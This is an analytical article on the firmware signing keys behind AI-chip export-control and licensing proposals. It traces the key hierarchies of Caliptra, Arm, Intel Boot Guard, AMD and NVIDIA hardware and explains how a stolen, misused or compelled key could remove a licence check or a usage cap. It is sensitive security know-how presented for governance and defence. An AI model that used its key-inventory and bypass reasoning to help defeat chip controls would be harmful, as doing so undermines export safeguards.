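# Firmware signing keys and the enforcement of policies on AI chips: theft, insider misuse and legal compulsion

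## How a chip decides which firmware to run

AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models. The United States has restricted their export since October 2022. Researchers have since proposed building restrictions into the chips themselves, so that a chip stops working without a current licence, limits how much computing it does, or reports its location. A deployment policy is a rule about where a chip may be used, who may use it, or how much they may use it.

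The quickest way to put a policy on an AI chip is through its firmware, the low-level code that starts the device and controls it beneath the operating system. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) estimates that a licensing scheme delivered as a firmware update could be in use within a year in the best case, while one built into new hardware would take two to four years. But anyone who can replace the firmware can also remove the policy. Chips guard against this by refusing to run firmware that lacks a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. The manufacturer makes those signatures with a secret number called the signing key, so a policy in firmware is only as reliable as the control over that key.

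### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware sits in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off (US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?*, 2018). An AI accelerator usually has several components with their own firmware. Different manufacturers make some of those components (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025), so a single board can depend on several signing keys.

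A hash function turns a file of any size into a short digest of fixed length. SHA-384, a common choice for firmware, produces a digest of 384 bits (48 bytes). Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the file.

A signature scheme uses two linked numbers: a private key, which the manufacturer keeps secret and uses to make signatures, and a public key, which is used to check them. The manufacturer can give the public key to everyone because nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from it. To sign a release, the manufacturer computes its digest and feeds the digest and the private key into the signing algorithm, which outputs the signature. A device that receives the release recomputes the digest and feeds it, the signature and the public key into a checking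 algorithm, which returns true or false. According to NIST's signature standard, only someone with the private key can generate a signature that passes. Anyone who has the file can still read signed firmware unless the manufacturer also encrypts it.

### The acceptance rule

A firmware file ready for loading is an image. The chip applies this rule to it:

> Run the image only if Verify(public key, Hash(image), signature) = true **and** version ≥ rollback counter.

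The second condition is needed because signatures do not expire. A release that predates a policy or has a known flaw would still pass the first test for as long as the chip lasts. The chip therefore keeps a rollback counter that can only increase, usually stored in fuses, which are one-time programmable bits. If the counter is at 5, the chip refuses a correctly signed image with version 4 but accepts versions 5 and 6.

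Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, the unchangeable code and key data in a chip from which every later check starts. CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open-source hardware consortium, publishes it for data-centre chips, and AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the contributors. The *Caliptra* specification for the start-up code requires a firmware version "greater than or equal to" the value of the fuse counter, whereas Petrie writes "greater than" in describing the same protection. Blocking version 5 therefore means raising the counter to 6 under Caliptra's rule, while 5 would be enough under Petrie's wording.

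The version in the rule is a separate security number, which need not change with every release. The manufacturer raises it when it wants to be able to block all earlier releases. CHIPS Alliance requires the counter to support values up to at least 64 and expects manufacturers to use the feature sparingly. The counter does not prevent a chip's owner from moving back and forth between releases that share a security number.

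The formula is simplified in one respect. Caliptra's signature covers only a short header, which contains the hash of a table of contents, which contains the hash of each piece of code. Changing any byte of the code still breaks the chain, and the chip has fewer signatures to check. Anyone relying on the rule should also check for an exception, because a Caliptra fuse can turn off rollback checking entirely for systems that handle it elsewhere.

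### One start-up

In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the next stage's signature before running it. Caliptra does this roughly as follows.

1. Power comes on and the chip runs code from read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. Fuses supply a hash of the manufacturer's list of public keys, a record of which keys the manufacturer has revoked, and the rollback counter.
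2. The ROM code receives the first firmware package, which carries the key list, the public keys in use and the signatures. It hashes the list and compares the result with the fuses. On a production chip a mismatch ends the start-up. The code then confirms that the keys in use are on the list and that no fuse has revoked them.
3. It checks the signatures on the header.
4. It checks the table of contents against the header, the version against the counter, and each piece of code against its hash in the table.
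5. It records the hash of the first replaceable code and hands over control. Further firmware on the chip follows the same pattern, with code that has already passed a check loading, checking and recording what comes next.

The fuses hold a hash of the public key because fuse space is scarce. In one signature scheme that Caliptra supports, which is meant to resist quantum computers, the public key takes 2,592 bytes and its hash takes 48. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* describes the same way of saving space, in which the image includes the full key and the chip stores only enough data to identify it.

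A chip "trusts" a key if it can trace that key to its fuses or to a stage it has already checked. Early stages matter most because malicious code that passes the first check can skip every later one.

### One signed update

An author writes and builds the code for a new release. The release then goes through the signing service, meaning the people, approvals and machines the manufacturer uses to submit and sign it. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021) describes the remaining steps for small networked devices, and the parts are much the same for larger ones. The firmware image comes with a manifest, a signed description of which devices the image is for, its place in the sequence of releases and how to install it. The device's operator decides whether to deploy the update, so the author cannot push it out directly.

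Before installing an update, the device checks that the image was signed with a key it trusts, is not corrupted, is meant for this model, and is not older than the firmware now running. If the image passes, the device stores it and typically restarts. The start-up code then checks the image again before running it, since the stored copy could have been altered after the first check. Devices may keep the previous image as a backup in case the update fails. Caliptra can also update without a restart. In that case it repeats the whole check, requires the same manufacturer keys as at the last full start-up, and keeps running the existing firmware if the new image fails.

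Installing an update is not enough to enforce a policy, because the old release still has a valid signature and will run until someone raises the rollback counter. Petrie would have the factory raise the counter on new chips and ask the owners of chips already sold to raise it when they first install the licensing firmware. Owners who do not want a licensing scheme have an incentive to skip this step, so Petrie wants evidence afterwards that the counter has been raised.

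### Attestation and the three kinds of key

Attestation gives an outside party evidence of which firmware a chip has loaded, in the form of a report signed by the chip. The outside party sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the recorded hashes of its firmware, which prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The report can also cover settings, such as whether rollback checking is off. The chip signs with an attestation key, which is separate from the firmware signing key. In CHIPS Alliance's design, each chip derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and the hash of its firmware, so different firmware produces a different key. A thief with the manufacturer's signing key could get a chip to accept malicious firmware, but could not with that key alone make the chip report the approved version.

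Some policies need a third key. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it holds a current, signed usage licence. In Petrie's version, a regulator signs the licences with its own key.

| Key | Who holds the private half | What it signs | Where the public half is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | The manufacturer | Firmware releases | In the firmware package, with a hash in the chip's fuses to check it |
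| Attestation key | Each chip, one of its own | Reports on loaded firmware | In a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer |
| Licence key | The regulator | Usage licences for particular chips | Inside the signed firmware |

The last cell of the table matters most because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware image, so only the manufacturer's signature protects it. Someone who can sign firmware can replace that public key or delete the licence check without having the regulator's private licence key. Stealing the licence key is also serious, because the thief can forge licences, but it doesn't let them change the firmware.

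### What a valid signature proves

NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances, that the claimed signatory signed the information and that the information has not changed since. The second follows from the mathematics, but the first depends on the assumption that only the signatory used the private key. The check takes in a public key, a digest and a signature, none of which identifies the person who signed. Product documentation from Pelion, a device-management company, makes a narrower claim, that a valid signature implies whoever made it had access to the private key. A valid signature therefore proves that someone able to use the key approved the exact bytes being checked.

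That is still useful. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) notes that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence. After an incident, the signature ties a bad release to a particular key, though not to a person.

The signature check works on a digest of the firmware and returns "true" for any correctly signed release, even a sabotaged one. A valid signature is therefore not evidence that anyone reviewed the code. It also does not show that the signer acted freely, because a signature made under a court order or a threat is just as valid.

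### Three ways the rule fails

If the signature shows only that someone able to use the key approved the code, the failures can be sorted by who signed it and why.

An outsider who steals a copy of the signing key can sign any number of firmware images on a private machine, and the manufacturer's signing service will have no record of them. The manufacturer may not find out about the theft until one of the images turns up.

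People entitled to use the key may also misuse it. An employee can submit firmware that should not be released, or hide a backdoor in code that an honest colleague then signs. Someone can also sign a release by mistake, and the chip will accept it. In these cases the key never leaves its storage, so better storage does not help. Petrie identifies both theft of the manufacturer's key and the risk that a manufacturer's employee adds a backdoor or builds a modified version.

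The acceptance rule also allows a case that is not on his list. A court or government may order the key holder to sign firmware, and the chip will run it. Nobody has stolen anything in this case, and the staff may be acting lawfully and with every internal approval, though against their own judgement.

### What makes a key a single point of failure

A signing key is a single point of failure for a policy if misuse of that one key is enough to defeat the policy on every chip that trusts it. Misuse here covers use of the key by a thief, by a rogue insider or under legal compulsion.

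Signed firmware has no effect until someone installs it. In ordinary computer security, this is a real obstacle because the attacker has to get the code onto someone else's machine. Deployment policies often lack this protection. The person who wants the restriction removed may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to the machine and will install the firmware willingly.

CHIPS Alliance provides for the owner of a Caliptra chip to sign firmware as well as the manufacturer. If the chip's fuses fix the owner's key, an intruder needs both keys to sign firmware that the chip will run. The second signature adds no protection against the owner, who already holds one of the keys, so the manufacturer's key is still a single point of failure for a policy meant to bind owners.

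The number of keys can also overstate the protection they give. Caliptra checks each party's signature under two different algorithms, so a mathematical break in one is not enough to forge a signature. But if one signing service holds both of the manufacturer's keys, a corrupt release or legal order that obtains one signature also obtains the other, so the second key adds no protection in those cases.

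Some attacks need no signing key. Petrie and Aarne describe physical interference with a chip's power supply that can make the signature check pass wrongly on devices without protection. An attacker has to do this on the hardware itself, and Petrie doubts that anyone could do it reliably across thousands of chips. Signing firmware, however, takes the same effort for one chip as for all of them. A manufacturer can reduce the number of chips that depend on any one key by using different keys for different products or customers, which is called segmentation, but each key is still a single point of failure for the chips that use it.

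## Tracing the keys in Arm, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware

An AI server contains processors and controllers from several companies, and each component may check its firmware against a different key. Anyone who relies on the server to enforce a policy needs an inventory of those keys. For each key, it should list who holds the private half, where the device stores the public half, what code the holder can sign, and whether anyone can replace the key after sale.

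Chip makers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA design the processors, and server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro build them into machines. Both kinds of company usually have signing keys, and one processor often depends on keys from both.

### Arm's TrustZone and trusted boot

Arm designs processor cores and licenses them to other companies, which build them into their own chips. NVIDIA's Grace server processor uses Arm cores, and so do many of the small controllers in machines with Intel or AMD main processors. The root key for each of these chips belongs to the company that designed the chip or the company that built the device around it, and Arm has no key that signs firmware for all of them.

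TrustZone is a hardware feature that divides an Arm processor into a normal world, which runs the operating system and applications, and a secure world, which runs a small amount of code for sensitive work such as handling secret keys. The hardware labels every memory access with the world it came from and stops normal-world code from reading or changing secure memory. The operating system calls the secure world with a special instruction that passes control to firmware called the secure monitor.

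TrustZone isolates whatever code is in the secure world, but it does not verify signatures. It hides malicious code from the operating system as effectively as it hides genuine code. The operating system could not alter a usage cap in the secure world, but anyone able to load different secure-world code could remove it.

A separate start-up process, which Arm calls trusted board boot, keeps out unapproved code. Trusted Firmware-A, an open-source project, provides reference code that chip makers adapt. The process uses certificates, which here are short signed files. A key certificate contains a public key for checking the next certificate, and a content certificate contains the hash of a firmware image. The standard sequence is as follows.

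1. The processor starts in the secure world and runs code from ROM. The chip holds a hash of the root public key, typically in fuses.
2. The ROM code reads a content certificate with the root key's signature. It hashes the next boot loader, compares the result with the hash in the certificate, and runs the loader if the two match.
3. The loader reads a key certificate, also with the root key's signature. This one contains a public key for the secure world and another for the normal world.
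4. For each piece of secure-world firmware, including the secure monitor, the loader follows two more certificates. The secure-world key signs a key certificate for that piece, and the key named there signs a content certificate with the firmware's hash.
5. The loader checks the normal world's boot loader in the same way, starting from the normal-world key. It then hands control to the secure monitor.

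The full reference design has seven keys: the root key, one for each world, and one for each of four firmware images. Someone with the key for the normal world's boot loader can sign a replacement and use it to attack the operating system, but cannot sign a new secure monitor. The holder of the root key can issue new certificates for everything below it. Seven organisations could each hold one key, or one company could keep them all in one signing service.

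The root key's holder can replace the keys below it after sale by signing a new certificate that contains a different public key. Without a version check, the chip would still accept the old certificate, just as it would accept old firmware. Certificates therefore carry version numbers, which the chip compares with a separate rollback counter for each world. Removing a stolen lower key requires both a new certificate and a higher counter value. The root key is harder to replace because its hash is permanent on most chips.

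Trusted Firmware-A also supports a layout with two root keys, the second of which covers the normal world. A chip maker can then control the secure world while a device maker controls the rest. Someone who stole the device maker's key could not use it to rewrite a policy in the secure world.

### Intel Boot Guard

Intel Boot Guard protects system firmware, which prepares the main processor and starts the operating system. On current servers, this firmware follows the UEFI industry standard, though many people still call it the BIOS. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) list the parts of Boot Guard, in which Intel's code comes before any code from the server maker.

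1. The processor loads a small program from Intel, the authenticated code module, and checks Intel's signature on it using key data built into the processor.
2. The module reads the Key Manifest, a signed file from the server maker. It hashes the public key that comes with the manifest, compares the result with a hash in fuses, and then checks the signature.
3. The Key Manifest contains the hash of a second public key. The module uses that key to check another signed file, the Boot Policy Manifest.
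4. The Boot Policy Manifest contains the hash of the initial boot block, which is the first part of the server maker's own firmware. The module hashes the block and lets it run if the hashes match.

Boot Guard's checks end with the initial boot block. That block has to check the rest of the system firmware, using whatever method and keys the server maker chose. The server maker also decides at the factory whether to turn Boot Guard on and whether a failed check stops the machine, so a buyer cannot assume that a server with an Intel processor runs these checks or enforces them.

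Matrosov and Pagani, of the firmware security company Binarly, write in their slides that the fuses hold the hash of the Key Manifest, which nobody can change. According to an earlier Binarly article (2023), the fuses, which are in the chipset, hold the hash of the public key that checks the manifest. The difference matters for recovery. If the fuses fixed the manifest itself, the server maker could never change it. Because they fix the key, the server maker can sign a new Key Manifest that names a different key for the Boot Policy Manifest. The server maker can therefore replace the lower of its two keys with a firmware update, but the upper one is permanent. Replacing the lower key leaves the same problem with old signed files as in Arm's design.

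Intel's key gives its holder more power than the server maker's keys do, because the code it signs runs first. The holder could sign a module that skips the server maker's manifests. The server maker's keys let someone sign system firmware for that maker's machines, but not alter Intel's module.

Firmware updates involve another key. UEFI machines receive updates in packages called capsules, and the update program checks a capsule's signature before writing to flash memory. Binarly found that MSI's machines used separate keys for capsules and Boot Guard, and identified both among files stolen from the company. Someone attacking another person's machine over a network benefits from having both, because the capsule key gets the update installed and the Boot Guard key gets it through the start-up check. A machine's owner may be able to write to the flash memory directly, so the start-up key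 matters more than the capsule key for a policy that binds owners.

Intel also signs other parts of the platform, including a module that measures the code for System Management Mode, a part of the firmware with more privileges than the operating system. Matrosov and Pagani scanned their collection of firmware and found that 68% of the certificates for this module had expired. They do not count that as a vulnerability, but it illustrates that an expiry date does little to retire old signed firmware unless the device enforces it.

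An inventory based on design documents can also be wrong about who holds a key. Each server maker should have generated its own Boot Guard keys, but Binarly found the same keys in products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel's server business. Intel said some production systems had used the example keys from its reference code. A buyer can catch this by comparing the public keys in machines from different makers.

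### AMD's Platform Security Processor and Platform Secure Boot

AMD's processors contain a smaller processor called the Platform Security Processor (PSP), which AMD now calls the AMD Secure Processor. The PSP has its own Arm core and starts before the main cores, which stay off until it releases them.

The PSP first runs code in ROM, which checks AMD's root public key against a hash built into the chip and then uses the key to verify the PSP's boot loader in flash memory. The boot loader loads more firmware signed by AMD, including the code that sets up the server's memory. AMD is the only signer up to this point, so neither the server maker nor the machine's owner can change the PSP's firmware.

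Besides start-up, AMD's key covers the firmware behind Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which encrypts virtual machines' memory so that the server's operator cannot read it. AMD also signs microcode, the patches that change how the processor carries out instructions. However, Google researchers found a way to make microcode updates that passed the check without AMD's approval.

Platform Secure Boot extends the chain to the system firmware. To use it, a server maker writes a hash of its own public key into fuses inside the AMD processor. At every later start, the PSP checks the first part of the system firmware against that key before releasing the main cores. The system firmware then checks the code that runs after it, as on an Intel machine.

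Without those fuses, the PSP still requires AMD's signature on its own code but does not check the server maker's firmware. Two servers with the same processor model can therefore have different inventories, depending on whether the server maker used the feature, so a buyer has to ask about the particular machine.

The fuses also tie the processor to the server maker that programmed them. The processor will not start with another maker's firmware, even on an otherwise compatible board. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) mentions that a processor vendor may restrict its chip to a specific server maker. This restriction is meant to protect firmware, but it already limits where a buyer can use a chip, and it is permanent because nobody can reset the fuses.

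In both Intel's and AMD's designs, the chip maker's code runs first and checks the server maker's code, so the chip maker's key is the more powerful of the two. The designs differ in where they store the hash of the server maker's key. Intel's is in fuses in the chipset, according to Binarly, so a buyer can leave it behind by moving the processor to another board. AMD's is in fuses in the processor itself, so it moves with the processor.

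### NVIDIA data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA signs the firmware for its own GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for the company, state that its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the Blackwell generation that followed run only firmware signed by NVIDIA. They also state that once firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. In the published descriptions, server makers hold no key in this process.

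NVIDIA has released much less detail than Arm. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's start-up from driver code, patents, talks and forum posts. The reconstructed sequence is roughly as follows.

1. On boards that have one, an external root of trust starts first. This is a separate chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which NVIDIA calls the CEC. It authenticates the GPU's stored firmware.
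2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), inside the GPU, starts from its own ROM, which authenticates the FSP's firmware again.
3. NVIDIA's driver, running on the host processor, gives the FSP the location of the next piece of firmware along with a signature. The FSP checks the firmware and runs it.
4. That firmware checks and starts the main firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initialises the GPU and manages its resources.
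5. The GSP starts SEC2, a security processor that handles much of the work of confidential computing. This is NVIDIA's name for a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's operator.

The order comes from a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum about how the root of trust relates to SEC2. In it, a person whom Gu and colleagues identify as an NVIDIA engineer told a user that the external chip also controls the board's flash memory and any updates to it. A bug in either the external chip or the FSP's ROM would leave the other check in place. But if both accept the same NVIDIA key, someone who stole that key could defeat both checks. Neither the forum answers nor the paper settles whether the keys differ.

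Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives more detail on the third step for Hopper and Blackwell. The driver sends a SHA-384 hash, a public key for 3,072-bit RSA (a widely used signature scheme) and a signature, and the FSP checks the signature using that public key. Anyone can make a key pair and send the matching public key, so the chip must have some way to confirm that the key is NVIDIA's. It could compare the key with a stored hash, as in Caliptra, but the kernel documentation does not describe how the chip does this.

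Gu and colleagues infer from driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, but the Linux kernel documentation rules out any role for SEC2 on Hopper or Blackwell. The two sources may be describing different products or driver versions. NVIDIA is the signer in both accounts, so the disagreement does not change the inventory.

#### Rollback protection and key revocation

NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100, lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation as functions of the external chip (NVIDIA, 2024). The chip authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before letting the GPU start from them. Petrie infers from the brief that the board must have protected memory to store a minimum firmware version. He could not tell how much of that memory is free, which matters because his licensing scheme would need space for the chip to record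 which licences it has used.

The brief's description covers firmware stored on the board, but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA usually ships the GSP's firmware with its driver, so the host machine supplies it at start-up. An owner who keeps an old driver also keeps old GSP firmware with a valid signature. NVIDIA may apply a rollback counter to these files too, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing mode is meant to handle. Anyone planning to put a licence check in the GSP's firmware would need NVIDIA to confirm that rollback protection covers that firmware and works when confidential computing is off.

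NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* raises the same question. It says that for customers who use NVIDIA's confidential computing features with version 1.8.0 or later of the firmware for eight-GPU Hopper boards, returning to version 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean that the hardware refuses the older version, which is necessary for enforcing a policy, or only that NVIDIA will not help a customer who installs it.

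Key revocation may depend on the exact board. During a shortage of an earlier model of the external chip, NVIDIA omitted it from some versions of the 80 GB A100 and five other products in Ampere, the generation before Hopper. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, a notice to customers, states that the versions without the chip keep secure boot, secure updates and rollback protection but lose firmware attestation, key revocation and updates through the management controller. Only the part number distinguishes the two versions.

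The loss is serious for a policy because a board without the external chip lacks a function that might let it stop accepting a stolen signing key. A rollback counter would not make up for this, because a thief with the key can sign firmware with any version number. NVIDIA's notice concerns only Ampere, but the forum answers say "if present" when describing the external chip on Hopper, so a buyer of H100s also has reason to ask whether the boards include it.

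NVIDIA writes that it added "firmware revocation" over its Turing and Ampere generations, a term that can be confused with key revocation. Revoking firmware blocks particular releases, so it can deal with a flawed one. Dealing with a stolen key requires revoking the key itself, which blocks everything the key has signed or will sign.

#### Where the public record stops

Petrie calls public documentation on the security features of AI chips "quite limited", and it still is. The sources discussed here do not establish how many firmware signing keys NVIDIA has, or whether the H100 and Blackwell products share any of them. They also do not establish how many times a board can revoke a key before it runs out of replacements, or whether NVIDIA or Microchip signs the external chip's firmware. Gu and colleagues could not determine which processor inside the GPU produces attestation reports, because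 a talk by NVIDIA's engineers identifies it as the FSP and the company's patents identify it as SEC2. Outsiders have to rely on NVIDIA to answer most of these questions.

Despite the lack of documentation, the threat model for confidential computing is fairly close to the one a deployment policy needs. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who controls the host machine and can load different firmware onto the GPU, which is roughly the position of an owner who wants to remove a restriction. But confidential computing has a different goal, which is to protect a customer's data from the machine's operator. The operator can leave it off and still use the GPU.

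Some settings also change without new firmware. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP gives access to stored settings for features such as confidential computing mode, memory error correction and the links between GPUs. A policy that relied on one of these settings would need separate protection for it, because signing the firmware does not control who may change it.

#### NVIDIA's other signing keys

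NVIDIA also has keys that sign statements about GPUs. It gives each GPU an identity key during manufacture and signs a certificate for that key, which chains through other certificates to NVIDIA's root. When a customer's software checks a GPU, it compares the hashes in the attestation report with a list of approved values. NVIDIA publishes and signs this list, and Gu and colleagues show that the list has its own certificate chain.

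Someone with the key that signs NVIDIA's list of approved firmware hashes could make checking software accept the hash of firmware that NVIDIA never approved, but could not use that key to load firmware onto a GPU. Someone who also had the firmware signing key could hide an attack from anyone who relies on NVIDIA's list. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy of the approved hashes for the releases it has reviewed.

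### The management controller, network card and host processor

Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main board that technicians use to run the machine remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it has its own memory and network connection, and it can turn the server on and off and update both the system firmware and the GPU's firmware. The server maker usually signs the controller's firmware.

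The controller's signing key cannot be used to sign firmware for other parts. The controller can deliver an update to a GPU, but the GPU will still reject firmware without NVIDIA's signature. In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA also restricts the controller's access to basic information about the card's health. Someone with the controller's signing key would be in a position to install older signed firmware or hold back a new release. Holding back a release could delay a policy that arrives as an update.

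Network cards also run firmware. NVIDIA's networking documentation refers to the main firmware of its ConnectX cards and the embedded processor cores that run it. On cards that verify their firmware, the card's maker normally holds the signing key. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the network card or the management controller could enforce a policy on GPUs, since both are positioned to observe or control an accelerator. The policy would then also depend on that component's signing key.

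The host processor brings the Intel or AMD keys described above. NVIDIA's confidential computing depends on the host chip maker's key as well as NVIDIA's own, because it works only together with the equivalent feature of an Intel or AMD processor. The driver that sets up the GPU runs in a protected virtual machine on that processor, and Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

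After the system firmware has started, UEFI Secure Boot checks the operating system's boot loader. A Platform Key controls who may change the Secure Boot settings. Keys below it authorise updates to two lists, one of accepted signers and programs and one of blocked ones. Server makers install the Platform Key, and many also load certificates from Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical. These keys are stored in rewritable memory, and on most servers the owner can replace them. UEFI Secure Boot can therefore help an owner keep intruders out, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a rule that the owner wants to evade.

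Matrosov and Pagani counted 178 different Platform Keys in Lenovo firmware from 2021 to 2025, 28 in Dell's and 4 in Supermicro's. A company with more keys can use each one for a smaller group of products.

### The signers in one server

Gu and colleagues tested a machine with two AMD EPYC processors and eight H100s, with Ubuntu Linux as the host operating system. They do not name the server maker or the network card. If the server maker uses Platform Secure Boot and signs the management controller's firmware, the network card is a ConnectX, and UEFI Secure Boot is on with the usual certificates, the signers are as follows.

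- AMD signs the PSP's firmware, the memory encryption firmware and the microcode.
- The server maker signs the system firmware and the management controller's firmware.
- NVIDIA signs the firmware for the GPUs and the network card.
- Microsoft signs the first small loader that Ubuntu uses, because most machines already accept Microsoft's certificate.
- Canonical, which produces Ubuntu, signs the main boot loader and the operating system's kernel.

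That makes five organisations, three of which sign firmware. A network card from another company would add a sixth, and the storage drives could add more. The eight GPUs add no signers beyond NVIDIA, so the number of chips in a machine does not reliably indicate how many companies can change what it runs.

These five have unequal power over a policy in the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA can replace that firmware. AMD and the server maker can interfere with the host and with the delivery of updates, but cannot sign a GPU image. Microsoft and Canonical sign code that runs even later. In all these designs, physical attacks can defeat a signature check without any key.

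### The key inventory

The table describes typical arrangements, and an individual server maker may have left a feature off. "Replaceable" means that machines already sold can be made to use a different key.

| Key | Who holds the private half | Where the public half is | What the holder can sign | Replaceable after sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: root key | Chip maker or device maker | With the certificates; hash in the chip | First boot loader, and certificates for all lower keys | Usually not |
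| Arm: lower keys | Chip maker, device maker or software supplier | In certificates that lead back to the root key | Secure-world or normal-world firmware, depending on the key | Yes, with new certificates and a higher rollback counter |
| Intel: startup module key | Intel | Key data built into the processor | The module that runs before the server maker's firmware | No |
| Intel Boot Guard: Key Manifest key | Server maker | With the manifest; hash in chipset fuses | Key Manifests, which name the next key | No |
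| Intel Boot Guard: Boot Policy Manifest key | Server maker | With the manifest; hash in the Key Manifest | Approval of the initial boot block | Yes, with a new Key Manifest |
| UEFI: capsule key | Server maker | In the system firmware | Update packages | Yes, with a firmware update |
| AMD: root key | AMD | In flash memory; hash built into the processor | PSP firmware | No |
| AMD Platform Secure Boot: server maker's key | Server maker | With the system firmware; hash in processor fuses | First part of the system firmware | The fused hash is permanent |
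| NVIDIA: GPU firmware key or keys | NVIDIA | Sent with some firmware; method of recognition not described | GPU firmware | Revocable on boards with the external chip; number of replacements unknown |
| NVIDIA: approved-values key | NVIDIA | In certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's root | Lists of firmware hashes that checking software accepts | Yes, by changing the certificates and software |
| Management controller key | Usually the server maker | In the controller or its firmware | Management controller firmware | Depends on the controller |
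| Network card key | Usually the card's maker | In the card | Network card firmware | Depends on the card |
| UEFI Secure Boot: Platform Key | Server maker at first, then the owner if replaced | In rewritable memory on the main board | Changes to the keys that control the accepted and blocked lists | Yes, usually by the owner |

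## Which AI chip policies fail when a signing key fails

Someone who can use NVIDIA's signing key can change the firmware on its GPUs, but that does not defeat every deployment policy, because policies are enforced in different ways. Some proposals would have the firmware stop the chip. Others collect evidence, such as attestation or location reports, for people to act on. A third group uses contracts, records and inspections, which need no code on the chip.

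The table shows what happens to each policy if a chip runs a wrongly signed image, meaning one whose valid signature resulted from theft, misuse, error or compulsion.

| Policy | What enforces it | What a wrongly signed image achieves | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Firmware that halts a chip without a licence | Removes the check, or accepts someone else's licences | Attestation can reveal the change, if anyone asks for a report |
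| Usage cap | Firmware that counts work and halts the chip | Removes the cap or falsifies the count | Attestation, and outside signs such as electricity use |
| Attestation | The chip's attestation key and a list of approved firmware | Runs on the chip, but changes the hash in its report | The mismatch, unless someone has also altered the list |
| Timed location check | The chip's secret key and a trusted device nearby | Can stop the chip from answering | The distance limit, if firmware cannot copy the secret key |
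| Location software on the server | Software that the owner runs | Little that the owner could not do anyway | Site visits |
| Contracts and inspections | Companies, regulators and courts | Nothing directly | The whole policy |

### Offline licensing step by step

Petrie's 2024 design is a minimal version of offline licensing, an idea he takes from earlier reports by Aarne and colleagues and by Kulp and colleagues. The regulator issues each licence as a small signed file containing one chip's device ID, a licence number, and a usage allowance in clock cycles. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip is in use. Counting them doesn't require identifying what the chip is computing, which he thinks makes the scheme simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021.

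After secure boot, the chip works through these steps.

1. It looks in its memory for a licence and compares the device ID with its own. Without this check, an owner could use one licence on thousands of chips.
2. It compares the licence number with the highest number it has used before. The new number has to be larger, which prevents reuse.
3. It checks that the allowance makes sense. A negative number, for example, fails.
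4. It checks the regulator's signature, using a public key that is part of the firmware.
5. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and refuses to compute. If one passes, the chip records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. He does not give a clock speed, but at an assumed 1.7 GHz the licence lasts about a week:

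> 10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

At 1 GHz the same licence would last 11.6 days. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. A chip that restarts after two days at 1.7 GHz therefore loses the other 4.8 days and needs a new licence.

The record of used licences has to be in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip has 100 and each licence uses up one, licences of 6.8 days would last 680 days at most, less than two years. To cover five years, each licence would have to allow about 18 days of use.

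Longer licences weaken the regulator's control, because a stolen or smuggled chip keeps working until its allowance runs out. Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. For chips without suitable memory, he proposes that the chip send the regulator a fresh request containing random data at each start-up, and that the regulator sign and return it.

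### The manufacturer's key outranks the regulator's

The licence check looks like a second lock with a separate key, but the manufacturer controls how that lock works. The chip applies two rules in order:

> 1. Run the firmware if the manufacturer's signature is valid.
> 2. Compute if that firmware accepts the licence.

Whoever writes the firmware determines the second rule. Because the signed image contains the regulator's public key, someone with the manufacturer's signing key can replace the regulator's key or remove the check. They could also leave the check in place and stop the meter from counting down, while the owner keeps applying for licences so that the regulator's records look normal.

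To reduce the risk from a leaked licence key, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or some fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, imagines a similar scheme in his 2025 talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Six countries would each hold a key, and any four could issue a licence.

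That makes licences harder to forge, since a thief would need four keys instead of one, but the manufacturer can still remove the licence check with one signature on new firmware. This would be true even if all six regulators had to approve each licence. Foster wants to prevent any single government from deciding who may run AI chips, but a government that could make the manufacturer sign such firmware would not need the other five.

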